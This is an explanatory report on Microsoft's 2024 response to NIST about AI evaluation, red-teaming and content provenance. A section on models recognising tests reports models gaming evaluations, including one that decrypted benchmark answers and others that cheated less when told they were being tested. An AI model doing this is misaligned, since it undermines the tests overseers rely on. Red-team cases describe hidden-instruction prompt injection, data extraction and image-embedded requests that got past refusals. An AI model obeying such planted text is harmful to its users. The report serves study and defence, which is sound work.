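# Microsoft's 2024 response to NIST on its assignments under Executive Order 14110

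## What NIST asked in December 2023 and how Microsoft replied

On 2 February 2024, Microsoft sent the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a 25-page response to its public request for advice on artificial intelligence. NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes voluntary technical standards and guidance for companies and public bodies. It asked for advice because President Biden had recently given it a list of AI assignments, most of them due within nine months. Microsoft described how it manages the risks of generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video) and made 27 numbered recommendations to NIST.

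### The assignments under Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order assigned dozens of tasks to many agencies. NIST's request covered the tasks in Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11, some of which were formally assigned to the Secretary of Commerce.

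| Section | Task | Due | Microsoft's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | A companion, for generative AI, to NIST's existing risk framework | 26 July 2024 | None numbered |
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | An initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, above all harmful ones | 26 July 2024 | R1–R6 |
| 4.1(a)(ii) | Guidelines for red-teaming | 26 July 2024 | R7–R19 |
| 4.5(a) | A report on tracing, labelling and detecting synthetic content | 26 June 2024 | R20–R27 |
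| 11(b) | A plan for work with other countries on AI standards | 26 July 2024 | None numbered |

Red-teaming is the structured probing of an AI model or system, often as an adversary would, to find harmful behaviour or gaps in its protections. Synthetic content is material that an algorithm has generated or heavily altered. The report on synthetic content also had to cover ways of stopping generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people.

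NIST cannot punish anyone for ignoring its guidance, but the guidance can gain force when a binding rule refers to it. Section 4.2 of Biden's order required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health) to report their red-team results to the government, and the tests were to follow NIST's guidelines once those existed. Until the Commerce Department set another threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Any company planning a model of that size had a practical reason to care how NIST defined red-teaming, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He then told officials to review what agencies had done under it, in an order that the Federal Register (2025) printed at the end of that month.

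### The request and its docket number

On 21 December 2023, NIST (2023) published its request for information, a notice inviting comments before an agency writes guidance. In a press release two days earlier, NIST had promised to use the replies to draft guidance and then to invite comments on the drafts.

The request had three headings. Under safety and security, NIST asked what harms generative AI can cause, how developers, deployers and users should divide the work of managing them, and how to measure a system's capabilities. It also listed twelve topics on red-teaming, from the make-up of a good team to whether small organisations could afford the exercise. Under synthetic content, NIST asked how to authenticate and label material, and how well the labels withstand deliberate tampering. Under global standards, it asked about terminology, data practices, standards for particular uses such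 as facial recognition, and the effects of standards on competition and trade.

Comments were due by 2 February 2024 and could not exceed 25 pages. All of them would become public, so NIST would not accept confidential material. NIST also said it was more interested in "specific and actionable" information than in general statements about challenges and needs. It later listed about 240 comments, including ones from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, National Nurses United and a group of twenty US states.

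NIST gave two different docket numbers for finding these comments on regulations.gov, the federal comment site. Its Federal Register notice told readers to search for NIST-2023-0309, but a later bulletin, *Reminder to Submit Comments by 2/2/2024*, gave the number as NIST-2023-0009. The bulletin is almost certainly right. The site numbers each agency's dockets in sequence through the year, and Microsoft cites its comments on another recent NIST request under NIST-2023-0005, so a jump to 0309 would be very odd. The notice also carries an internal Commerce Department number, 231218-0309, whose last four digits were probably copied into the search instruction by mistake. Microsoft sent its response by email and put no docket number on it.

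Microsoft's response to NIST can also be confused with a letter that Microsoft (2024) sent on 27 March 2024 to a different Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, under docket NTIA-2023-0009. That letter concerns models whose weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output) are widely available for download. It belongs to a separate consultation under Section 4.6 of the order. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, signed both letters.

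### The shape of the response

In the cover letter to the February response (Microsoft, 2024), Crampton makes three requests. First, she wants NIST to write more detailed guidance and explain how the various practices fit together, for example by defining the link between red-teaming and evaluation, which are distinct but related. Second, she asks NIST to identify the important gaps and say which it will fill itself and which it will help others fill. Third, she wants NIST to keep moving industry, civil society, the US government and foreign partners towards common practices.

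Few respondents would have opposed any of these three requests, and only the one about gaps would force NIST to make awkward choices about its own resources. The numbered recommendations are more substantive: six on evaluation, thirteen on red-teaming and eight on synthetic content. In them, Microsoft asks NIST to define, provide, convene, catalogue or explore, and never to recommend that the government oblige companies to do something. That fits an agency without regulatory powers, but it also means that NIST could have granted all 27 without Microsoft taking on any new legal duty.

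Microsoft followed NIST's twelve red-teaming topics closely, using eleven of them as headings. NIST had also suggested thirteen topics for the companion to the risk framework, including what should count as an incident and how companies should disclose one. Microsoft addressed only one of these, current industry practice, by describing its own practices.

Much of the work Microsoft proposes would be done through the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), and four of the recommendations name it as the place to do the work. NIST had announced the consortium on 2 November 2023 in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice inviting organisations to describe the expertise, products, data or models they could bring. In February Microsoft wrote that it looked forward to taking part, and by its March letter it was a member. Such a consortium gives NIST access to knowledge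 it lacks and lets companies help write the guidance for their own products. In May 2026 the American National Standards Institute reported in *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) that the group had become the NIST AI Consortium, with a broader brief that includes promoting US-developed AI.

### Microsoft's account of its own risk management

NIST had to write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which it released in January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The framework is voluntary, and an organisation may adopt all or part of it. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* web page, NIST is now revising the framework, partly because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation,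 climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Microsoft arranges its account under the same four functions. To illustrate these, suppose Microsoft wants to sell insurers an assistant that reads a claim, summarises it and drafts a reply to the customer. The assistant would run on another developer's language model.

Govern covers the rules and responsibilities that exist before work on any one product starts. Under it, NIST looks for written policies, clear roles and executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk. At Microsoft, the team would already have to follow company standards on responsible AI, security, privacy and accessibility. Because the model comes from outside, the team would have to test how well it does this job. If the insurers also wanted the assistant to match a claimant's face to a passport photograph, Microsoft's Limited Access Framework would apply,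 because Microsoft treats facial recognition as a higher-risk capability and controls which customers may use it and for what purposes. Microsoft would also give the insurers a document explaining what the assistant can and cannot do.

Map means working out what could go wrong in the setting where people will use the product. The team begins with an impact assessment, which lists possible harms and remedies. For example, a summary might omit the fact that decides a claim. Privacy and security reviewers would add that claim files contain medical details, and that a fraudster could hide instructions to the model in an uploaded document. A red team would then attack the assistant to see how these failures happen and to look for others not on the list.

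In Measure, the team quantifies the harms it has mapped. It might count the summaries in a test set that contain statements the claim file doesn't support, add a safeguard, and count again. It would also check whether the assistant does worse for some groups of customers, perhaps those who write in imperfect English. Microsoft also has a scale for rating the severity of AI security flaws, monitors its systems for misuse, and repeats its measurements whenever a product or safeguard changes.

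In the Manage function, the team acts on what it has learned. The claims handler would see a notice that AI wrote the draft, and could check and edit it before sending. Filters would block some requests and outputs. After launch, staff would track how well the safeguards work, collect complaints and respond to incidents. If they found a new kind of failure, the team would return to mapping and measuring.

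These are sensible steps, and Microsoft links to published documents for many of them. But in this part of the response, Microsoft gives no result for any of its metrics, no level at which a risk becomes too high, and no example of a release that it stopped, delayed or narrowed. It says it convenes leaders "to make tough calls" but describes none of those calls. In the insurance example, an outsider would not know what share of unsupported summaries Microsoft would tolerate, or who would halt the launch if the share were higher.

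NIST treats these as central in the AI RMF. It expects an organisation to determine and document how much risk it will accept, make an initial go/no-go decision after Map, decide again in Manage whether deployment should proceed, and have a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. NIST asks organisations only to document these things, not to publish them, and a public comment with a page limit is a poor place for sensitive internal decisions. But NIST had also asked for repeatable ways to verify that risk-management techniques work, and a list of procedures cannot provide them. The account is good evidence of Microsoft's process on paper but very weak evidence that the process makes its products safer.

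Not much of Microsoft's reply was new. Microsoft (2023) had made fourteen voluntary commitments on AI in a document dated 19 July 2023. It promised that experts independent of the product team would red-team every high-risk system before deployment, and that it would share summaries of the tests with "key stakeholders". It also promised to attach signed information about origin to images from two of its products, finishing the engineering by the end of 2023, and to implement the AI RMF and attest to this in its contracts with customers. In its February response, Microsoft described independent red-teaming and signed origin information as existing practice. It said that it requires independent red-teaming of high-risk systems, which usually means that the red team answers to a different executive, and it named an image generator among the products that now carry the signed information.

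Microsoft's February response leaves out several commitments and proposals it had made in July. In July Microsoft had also promised that outside experts would test any new, highly capable model it trained itself. It had supported a licensing regime for highly capable models and a national registry of high-risk systems, and had suggested that federal agencies buy AI for critical decisions only from suppliers who attest to a minimum standard under the AI RMF. None of these proposals is among the 27 recommendations in the February response. Licensing and procurement rules are outside NIST's powers, which explains most of the omissions. It does not explain why Microsoft also left out its July proposal for a dedicated NIST office to promote the AI RMF and give continuing guidance on it, since that was clearly within NIST's remit.

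### Advice on standards

The last part of the response, a little over two pages long, covers Section 11 and has no numbered recommendations. Microsoft mainly advises NIST to use international standards wherever it can and avoid writing national ones that overlap with them. For instance, if a new term needs a definition, NIST should help revise an existing standard before it drafts a competing one. Microsoft would start with standards that apply to nearly all AI systems, such as those on terminology and data quality, and use their concepts in standards for particular uses. It does not want every product of AISIC to become a standard. It points out that there is no widely adopted technical standard for training AI models, and that developers have managed with common practices that grew out of academic papers and open-source projects.

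Microsoft singles out only one standard for assessing companies, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the management systems organisations use to govern their AI. Outside assessors can check a company against it, which is a real improvement on relying on the company's description of itself. But they check management practice, so a certificate would leave open the same questions about results and thresholds as Microsoft's own account.

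Microsoft also warns against government interests "picking (or being perceived to pick)" winners and losers among standards, and asks NIST to value industry consortia alongside formal international bodies. Earlier in the response, it offers as a model of good consensus work the specification of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an open standard for signed records of where a piece of content came from. Microsoft co-founded the coalition in 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic, and has built the standard into its own products. The response discloses this, and the standard may well deserve the praise. Still, C2PA is an industry consortium, so Microsoft stood to gain from both its general advice about consortia and the example it chose, and an endorsement by NIST would have come close to picking a winner. The standard also had other advocates among those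 who submitted comments to NIST, including Adobe, Intel, Truepic and the coalition itself.

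## Microsoft's February 2024 recommendations on evaluation and red-teaming

An auditor who checks a company's management practices can confirm that it tests its AI products, but learns little about the quality of the tests. Microsoft's first nineteen recommendations are about the tests themselves. R1–R6 cover evaluation, which measures how well a model or system performs and how often it causes a particular harm. R7–R19 cover red-teaming, which looks for failures that nobody has yet thought to measure.

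### Why Microsoft distrusts existing measurements

Microsoft says the basic problem is the lack of a widely recognised scientific method for showing that a measurement instrument is valid. An instrument here is any tool for measuring a capability or risk, such as a benchmark, a metric or a survey, and it is valid if it measures what its makers intended. Benchmarks often fall short. The questions may have leaked into a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory rather than skill. The dataset may be biased, or a small change in the wording of a prompt may change the result. Microsoft therefore wants people to put less weight on measurements until the methods improve.

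That is sound advice, but Microsoft doesn't quite follow it. It says metrics tailored to its own products, such as those for Bing Chat, have been "more useful and valid" than adapted public ones. It gives no evidence for this, and if nobody has an accepted way of proving validity, it is hard to see how Microsoft could know. The claim about usefulness is easier to believe, because products differ so much.

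Most evaluation work has gone into models, but people use systems, which combine a model with filters, data sources and an interface. Microsoft illustrates the difficulty of evaluating systems by comparing one that summarises tables of sales and customer data with one that summarises emails. An attacker could hide instructions in the material that either system reads, and both have to respond correctly when a user asks for a summary on a restricted topic. Although the systems share these risks, no single test input makes sense to both.

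A tester could fairly test the email system with an email that looks like a supplier's invoice and contains a hidden line telling the assistant to recommend a fraudulent website. The sales system expects rows and columns, so the tester would have to put the hostile line in a table, perhaps in a column for customer notes. If the tester sent it the emails anyway, it would mostly reply with error messages, and the tester would learn nothing about its safety. A careless scorer might even count these replies as passes, since none recommends the website. The two tests can share a description of the risk, and perhaps some software, but they need separate queries.

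What counts as good performance also depends on how a system is used. A system that answers factual questions should stick closely to its sources, but one that helps people write fiction need not. Perfect accuracy might be desirable in medical transcription, but a system that makes fewer errors than the average human transcriber could already be an improvement.

Microsoft worries that any measurement instrument will become outdated as models and measurement science change. It also wants better ways to measure systems after release. Testing before release protects users and covers rare cases, but only measurement during use shows how a product behaves with real people or whether it is getting worse. Post-release methods are less developed and raise difficult questions about access to users' data.

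### The six recommendations on evaluation

Microsoft asks NIST to begin with an ontology (R1), a map of the field that defines its terms and shows how different kinds of measurement relate. It also asks NIST to define what makes a measurement instrument good and how to check whether one meets that standard (R2). Microsoft suggests that an instrument should be valid and reliable, suit the particular product, adapt to others, make sense to different audiences, point to improvements and be easy to run repeatedly.

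Microsoft asks for guidelines on common errors, such as comparing scores obtained with different prompts (R3). It recommends that NIST coordinate with AI safety institutes abroad and help write an international standard for instruments (R4). It also asks for guidance on what developers should disclose about an instrument and how they should maintain it (R5). It requests a catalogue of the capabilities and risks that the US government most needs to measure, the projects working on them, and the instruments that meet NIST's criteria (R6).

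R6 depends heavily on R2, because NIST can't list valid instruments until it has a way to judge validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft Research, have since proposed one in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They borrow a method that social scientists use to measure contested concepts such as democracy. The evaluator starts with a broad concept, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds an instrument to fit that definition, and then takes measurements.

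The main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator chooses the groups and lists the linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The measurement instrument might be a set of instructions for human annotators, who count the patterns in each output. People with no technical training can challenge the definition because it is separate from the instrument. For example, someone with a disability might point out that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

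The evaluator then looks for seven kinds of evidence of validity. For example, scores should resemble those from another validated instrument for the same concept and differ from scores for something else, such as text that is merely hostile. They should also predict related facts outside the test.

This gives NIST much of what it would need for R2, but it sets no threshold for validity, and Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how much is enough. They also hold that evaluators must check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context, which complicates R6. An instrument that works for a chatbot answering tax questions might fail for one that counsels teenagers, so a catalogue would have to state the uses for which each instrument had been validated. Wallach and colleagues support their method with argument and examples, but they do not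 test whether instruments built this way predict real harm better than others do.

### When models recognise a test

For safety, the most important thing a test can predict is how a model will behave in real use. Microsoft's list of measurement problems omits one threat to such predictions, which is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. In 2026 researchers often reported this awareness, and not only in American models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

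A capability test can become unreliable if the model recognises it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. R3 mentions memorised answers, but this model obtained them during the test, so keeping the benchmark out of its training data would not have been enough to prevent this.

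The effect on safety tests is harder to determine. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the figures come from one task and one added line.

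A larger comparison suggests the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

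Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. Some of the researchers work at Microsoft. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. These averages don't support the researchers' conclusion that benchmarks overstate safety, since the models were slightly more cautious when told the situation was real than when told about a grader. The paper's evidence about scoring is stronger. Only 1 of 140 comparisons showed a significant effect of the introduction when the researchers scored the answers by searching for keywords, but 21 did when a language model judged them. The number of significant effects depended on the scoring method, which is an example of the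 problem behind R2.

The bias can run in either direction, so marking every test score down by a fixed amount won't correct for it. The best remedy is to compare test results with behaviour in use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Microsoft deserves credit for arguing in 2024 that tests before release should correspond more closely to measurements after release. But the company running a product usually holds the data for that comparison, and R1–R6 include no request that companies make the comparison or publish the result.

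### What red-teaming can find

Microsoft warns NIST not to treat red-teaming as "a panacea" or "a universal requirement". A red-teamer guesses which interaction will get past a system's protections, and tries it. A successful attempt proves that the system can fail, but it doesn't show how often the system will fail in ordinary use, because the red-teamer picked a prompt that seemed likely to work.

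In the email summariser example, a red-teamer might discover that a hidden instruction makes the tool display a malicious link. Evaluators could then measure the risk by writing several hundred emails with variations on the trick and counting how many succeed. Counting again after adding a filter would show whether the filter helps.

A red-team exercise also covers a limited scope at one point in time. Microsoft recommends other methods for continuous measurement, quick feedback on known risks, catching attackers after release, and sector-specific questions such as compliance with health privacy law. The academic survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) had reached a similar view, finding red-teaming valuable but arguing that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

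Microsoft later reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that its AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The paper's cases strongly support testing whole systems as well as models. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions, hid instructions that made the product write a script calling them, and ran the script to extract private data. In another, the weak point was an outdated video-processing component, which a test of the model alone would have missed. Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. For example, one model usually refused dangerous requests in text but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image.

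The team relies heavily on PyRIT, an open-source tool it developed to generate prompts, run attacks and score the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can make simple judgments, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. They also want people to choose which risks to pursue and to judge how a reply might affect someone in distress.

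Automation blurs Microsoft's distinction between red-teaming and measurement. PyRIT can repeat an attack many times and estimate how often it works. The team also did small-scale measurement when it tested an image generator for gender bias, running each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the pictures by hand. The distinction still matters for interpreting results, since readers can learn little about ordinary users from the success rate of prompts chosen by an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, are reporting on their own work and do not say how many serious flaws they found, how many they missed or whether any finding stopped a release.

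### The thirteen recommendations on red-teaming

Microsoft divides a red-teaming exercise into planning, testing and reporting. Planning includes setting the scope and choosing the team. The team may be broad for an open-ended search and more specialised for a single type of harm. A clear scope lets a later team repeat the exercise and see whether the safeguards have improved.

The planners must also decide whether to test the model, the system or both. Microsoft would let a company skip further red-teaming if it builds a low-risk system on a frontier model that has already been red-teamed extensively. For a high-risk system, the company might run its own open-ended exercise. Skipping further red-teaming is reasonable only if the model's developer explains what it tested, and even then the earlier exercise can't have covered parts that the company added later.

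Most of the recommendations ask NIST to write guidance on these steps:

| Purpose | What Microsoft asks NIST to do |
|---|---|
| Explain what red-teaming is | Define it and relate it to other tests (R8); describe the main assessment practices and when to use them (R9) |
| Fit it into the AI RMF | Give example criteria for when to red-team (R7); show how earlier risk work should guide planning (R11), how red-teaming can reveal whether safeguards work (R12), and how the whole sequence fits together (R15) |
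| Run and record an exercise | Recommend a process (R13) and a format for results (R14) |
| Share methods and findings | Create a community within AISIC (R10); report on gaps in the public databases of software vulnerabilities where AI is concerned (R16); gather good practice on sharing information from early users of the AI RMF (R17) |
| Find the right people | Add responsible-AI roles and skills to the NICE framework for the cybersecurity workforce (R18); match types of risk to the skills needed to find them (R19) |

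R15 repeats much of R11 and R12. R16 is among the most practical recommendations, because it would extend a reporting system that security researchers already use. Microsoft acknowledges that no equally established system exists for other harms, such as discriminatory output.

Guidance alone is not enough for some tests. A company needs both weapons specialists, whose knowledge is often secret, and skilled red-teamers to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Microsoft wanted lead government agencies to coordinate this work so that companies don't have to approach each specialised agency separately. It made no numbered recommendation about this because NIST cannot give other agencies orders. Legal barriers also hinder testing for child sexual abuse material.

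### Who decides what to test

Microsoft says a typical red-teaming exercise led by outside experts cost between $25,000 and $75,000 in early 2024, but gives no source or breakdown. It therefore wants each organisation to set risk-based criteria for when to red-team. At those prices, a small company with four products would pay between $100,000 and $300,000 to test each one once. Microsoft's own 80 operations would have cost between $2 million and $6 million over nearly four years, which is very little for a company of its size. Microsoft's stronger argument is that skilled red-teamers are scarce, so testing harmless products leaves them less time to test dangerous ones.

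But the arrangement lets a company decide which of its products skip red-teaming. Even an honest company could exempt a product with an unforeseen danger, because the criteria draw on impact assessments and threat models, which mostly list harms that somebody has foreseen. Red-teaming is most useful for finding harms that nobody has foreseen. A company could catch some of these mistakes by red-teaming a random sample of the products it rates low-risk, but Microsoft doesn't propose this, and in R7 it asks NIST only for examples of criteria, not for a minimum.

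Microsoft borrowed the idea of an independent red team from how banks check their financial models. The team usually answers to a different executive, so the manager who wants to launch the product doesn't control the testers' careers. This should make it easier for them to deliver bad news. But both executives work for a company that profits from the launch, and outsiders may never see the red team's findings. The red team's authority is also limited. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that it only identifies risks and leaves product teams to develop the remedies.

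Two trade bodies made similar recommendations in their own submissions to NIST. BSA (2024), which represents software companies, argued that the cost of red-teaming makes it most suitable for systems that pose significant risks. It also wanted policymakers to accept that companies can red-team internally, because the process may expose confidential information. ITI (2024), the Information Technology Industry Council, called for red-teaming to match the level of risk and for NIST to distinguish tests of models from tests of systems. It suggested drawing red-teamers from outside the development team and warned against locking companies into practices that would soon be outdated. This agreement is weak evidence that Microsoft was right, because Microsoft is a member of BSA and the companies that both bodies represent would bear the cost of a stricter rule.

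Groups without products to sell asked for more outside scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wanted compulsory external red-teaming for dual-use foundation models. The *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called for outside testers to have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to do the job properly.

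In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024), three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in a personal capacity, discussed how test results should affect decisions in more detail than Microsoft did. They asked developers of dual-use foundation models to name in advance the evaluation results that would indicate an unacceptable risk without further safeguards. Developers would also estimate the risk itself and compare it with a limit. For example, a developer might release a model only if it raised the chance of a biological attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%. Microsoft's criteria determine when a red team starts work, but R7–R19 don't specify which findings should stop a release.

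Microsoft's doubts about validity apply to these limits too. Schuett and colleagues concede that the link between evaluation results and real-world risk is still unclear, and that methods for estimating it are immature. A precise limit based on a poor measurement could give false comfort. But a developer that waits for the results before deciding what counts as too dangerous can explain away almost any of them. Publishing even a rough limit beforehand at least lets outsiders ask whether the model has crossed it and notice if the developer moves it.

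## Microsoft's February 2024 recommendations on AI-generated content

Microsoft's last eight recommendations, R20–R27, aim to help people find out where AI-generated content came from and to prevent two especially harmful kinds, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Tracing content is useful because a model that passes every safety test can still produce a convincing picture of something that never happened. Microsoft prefers to trace content with the C2PA standard, which it helped create.

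### How a content credential is made and checked

When someone makes a picture of a flooded polling station with an image generator that supports C2PA, the generator's software first writes a set of statements about the picture, such as when it was made, which tool was used, and that AI made it. The software then calculates a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's data. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, and finding another picture with the same hash is practically impossible. Adding the hash to the statements therefore ties them to this picture alone.

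Next, the software signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the generator's operator should hold. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact record. Recognised authorities issue certificates that link public keys to names, as they do for secure websites, and C2PA has had an official list of trusted authorities since January 2024 (C2PA, 2025). The signed record is called the content credential and is usually stored inside the file.

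When someone opens the picture, software that supports the standard validates the credential. It checks the signature, looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. If anyone has brightened the picture or altered the record since it was signed, validation fails.

A valid credential therefore proves who signed the record and that neither the record nor the picture has changed since. As C2PA explains, it doesn't prove that the record was true. If a newspaper signed a staged photograph, the credential would still be valid. The signer's name helps only people who have reason to trust the signer.

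### Whether C2PA has "no false positives"

Microsoft told NIST that watermarks, fingerprints and AI detectors are prone to errors, but that with C2PA tools "there are no false positives, false negatives, or probabilities of correctness". The polling station picture is a good test of this claim.

While the credential is intact, a validator reports that AI made the picture. The picture's maker then takes a screenshot, which is a new file with no credential, so the validator reports that it found none. Next, the maker signs the screenshot with a certificate stolen from someone else's device and adds a statement that a camera took the picture. Because the signature is genuine and the hash matches the screenshot, the validator reports a valid credential for a camera photograph unless somebody has reported the theft.

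Microsoft's claim is true in a narrow sense, because the validator checked the signatures correctly every time. But a voter wants to know whether AI made the picture. The voter gets the right answer at first, no answer after the screenshot, and a wrong answer at the end. Most people would call that wrong answer a false negative.

False positives are possible too. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes an attacker who makes a trivial edit to a genuine photograph with an AI tool. The new credential truthfully records the use of AI. If a website shows only a label saying AI modified the picture, people may dismiss a real event as fake. The report suggests showing viewers the original picture and the area that changed.

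Microsoft's comparison was also unfair to detectors, which are at least designed to answer the voter's question. Two pages later Microsoft conceded most of this, warning that an adversary could strip a credential and attach another to make an AI image look real or a real image look AI-generated. The earlier sentence therefore looks careless rather than deceptive, but anyone who read only that sentence would expect far too much of the standard.

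A 2025 case showed that validators can get even the narrow question wrong. On 27 August Nikon (2025) released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Eight days later it confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found in the mode that combines several exposures into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack used the flaw to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

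Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers also lost their proof of origin. But the available validation tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack turned the check on, the picture failed validation.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and detectors

Microsoft doesn't want NIST to rely on credentials alone, because the main alternatives fail in different ways.

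| Method | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content credential | A signed record attached to the file | Reliably shows the signer and any later change | A screenshot removes it |
| Invisible watermark | Tiny changes to the picture or sound that a decoder can find | Often survives screenshots | A skilled attacker can remove or forge it |
| Fingerprint | A "soft" hash, kept in a database, that small edits barely affect | Finds copies of known material | Misses new material, and can match two different pictures |
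| AI detector | A model that looks for traces of AI generation | Works on content that nobody has marked | Makes errors, especially when someone tries to fool it |

Publishing a watermark detector makes the watermark easier to defeat. An attacker can alter a picture slightly, submit it to the detector, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. With enough attempts, the attacker may also learn how to put the mark on a genuine photograph. Microsoft therefore thought it best to limit detectors to trusted parties, though it admitted that the public then can't check for watermarks itself. In R26, Microsoft asked NIST to consider research on whether a standard form of watermarking, perhaps part open and part secret, could ease this problem.

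California has since required large AI companies to offer the public a tool for detecting their own systems' content. The state's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). A survey by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all had public detectors by the end of the summer. OpenAI has also adopted Google's watermark, SynthID, which is a step towards the common approach in R26, although each company's detector still recognises only its own content. Young and colleagues accept that detectors may become public, but want companies to add protections first, such as several watermarks or unique keys.

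In R27, Microsoft asks NIST to lay the groundwork for standards on how well AI detectors and credential checkers perform, including which file formats the checkers must be able to read. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* makes the need obvious. The human rights group WITNESS and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested thirteen companies, including Microsoft, after the California law took effect. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one detector identified all the test images from its own company's generator.

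Detecting unmarked content is harder still. As evidence, Microsoft cited the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which it had co-sponsored in 2019 and in which the best entrant reached an average precision of roughly 65% on a hidden set of videos. Average precision differs from the share of correct answers, and it depends partly on how many of the test videos are fake, which Microsoft didn't mention. The detectors were also built years before the generators NIST was asking about, so the result is poor evidence of what detectors could do in 2024.

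Newer figures on detection vary widely. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite other research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult material, and sophisticated attacks sometimes cut the share of deepfakes detected to below 30%.

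A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong in half of its warnings when most of the pictures it checks are real. For example, a news agency might check 10,000 pictures, 500 of them made by AI. If the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it catches 475 of the AI pictures but also flags 475 of the 9,500 real ones. Young and colleagues add that the failures of a very good detector may do the most damage, because people will have learned to trust it.

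### Combining the methods

R24 asks NIST to explore whether combinations of credentials, watermarks and fingerprints work better than any one of them, including under attack. Microsoft later did some of this work itself. Young and colleagues listed 60 possible results of checking a file for a credential, then a watermark, then a fingerprint. They worked through these on paper and did not attack real files. They assumed that a company had made and signed the content on secure servers and kept databases linking all three methods.

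Of the 60 results, 20 gave high confidence that the file and its record were unchanged. In 16 of these, the file carried a valid credential. In the other four, the credential was missing or didn't match, but a watermark led to a stored copy of the original credential, whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint alone never gave high confidence. Some results are much more common than others, so these counts don't mean that a third of pictures can be verified. Young and colleagues expect most files to carry no usable information until C2PA is more widespread.

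The watermark route is also limited because it still needs a matching hash to give a high-confidence result. It works when someone removes the credential but leaves the picture untouched. A screenshot of the polling station picture has a different hash, so the result would be low-confidence even if the watermark survived and led back to the generator's record. Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave the others to forensic investigators. This would prevent some mistakes, but the voter would again learn nothing.

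The forged credential is a bigger problem. In Young and colleagues' proposed sequence, the software stops once it finds a valid credential, so it might never check for a surviving watermark that contradicts the forger's statement. They rely on keeping the list of trusted signers up to date, and acknowledge that a validator may display a forgery if the signer still appears trustworthy. Always checking for a watermark would be slower, but it would force the forger to remove the watermark as well.

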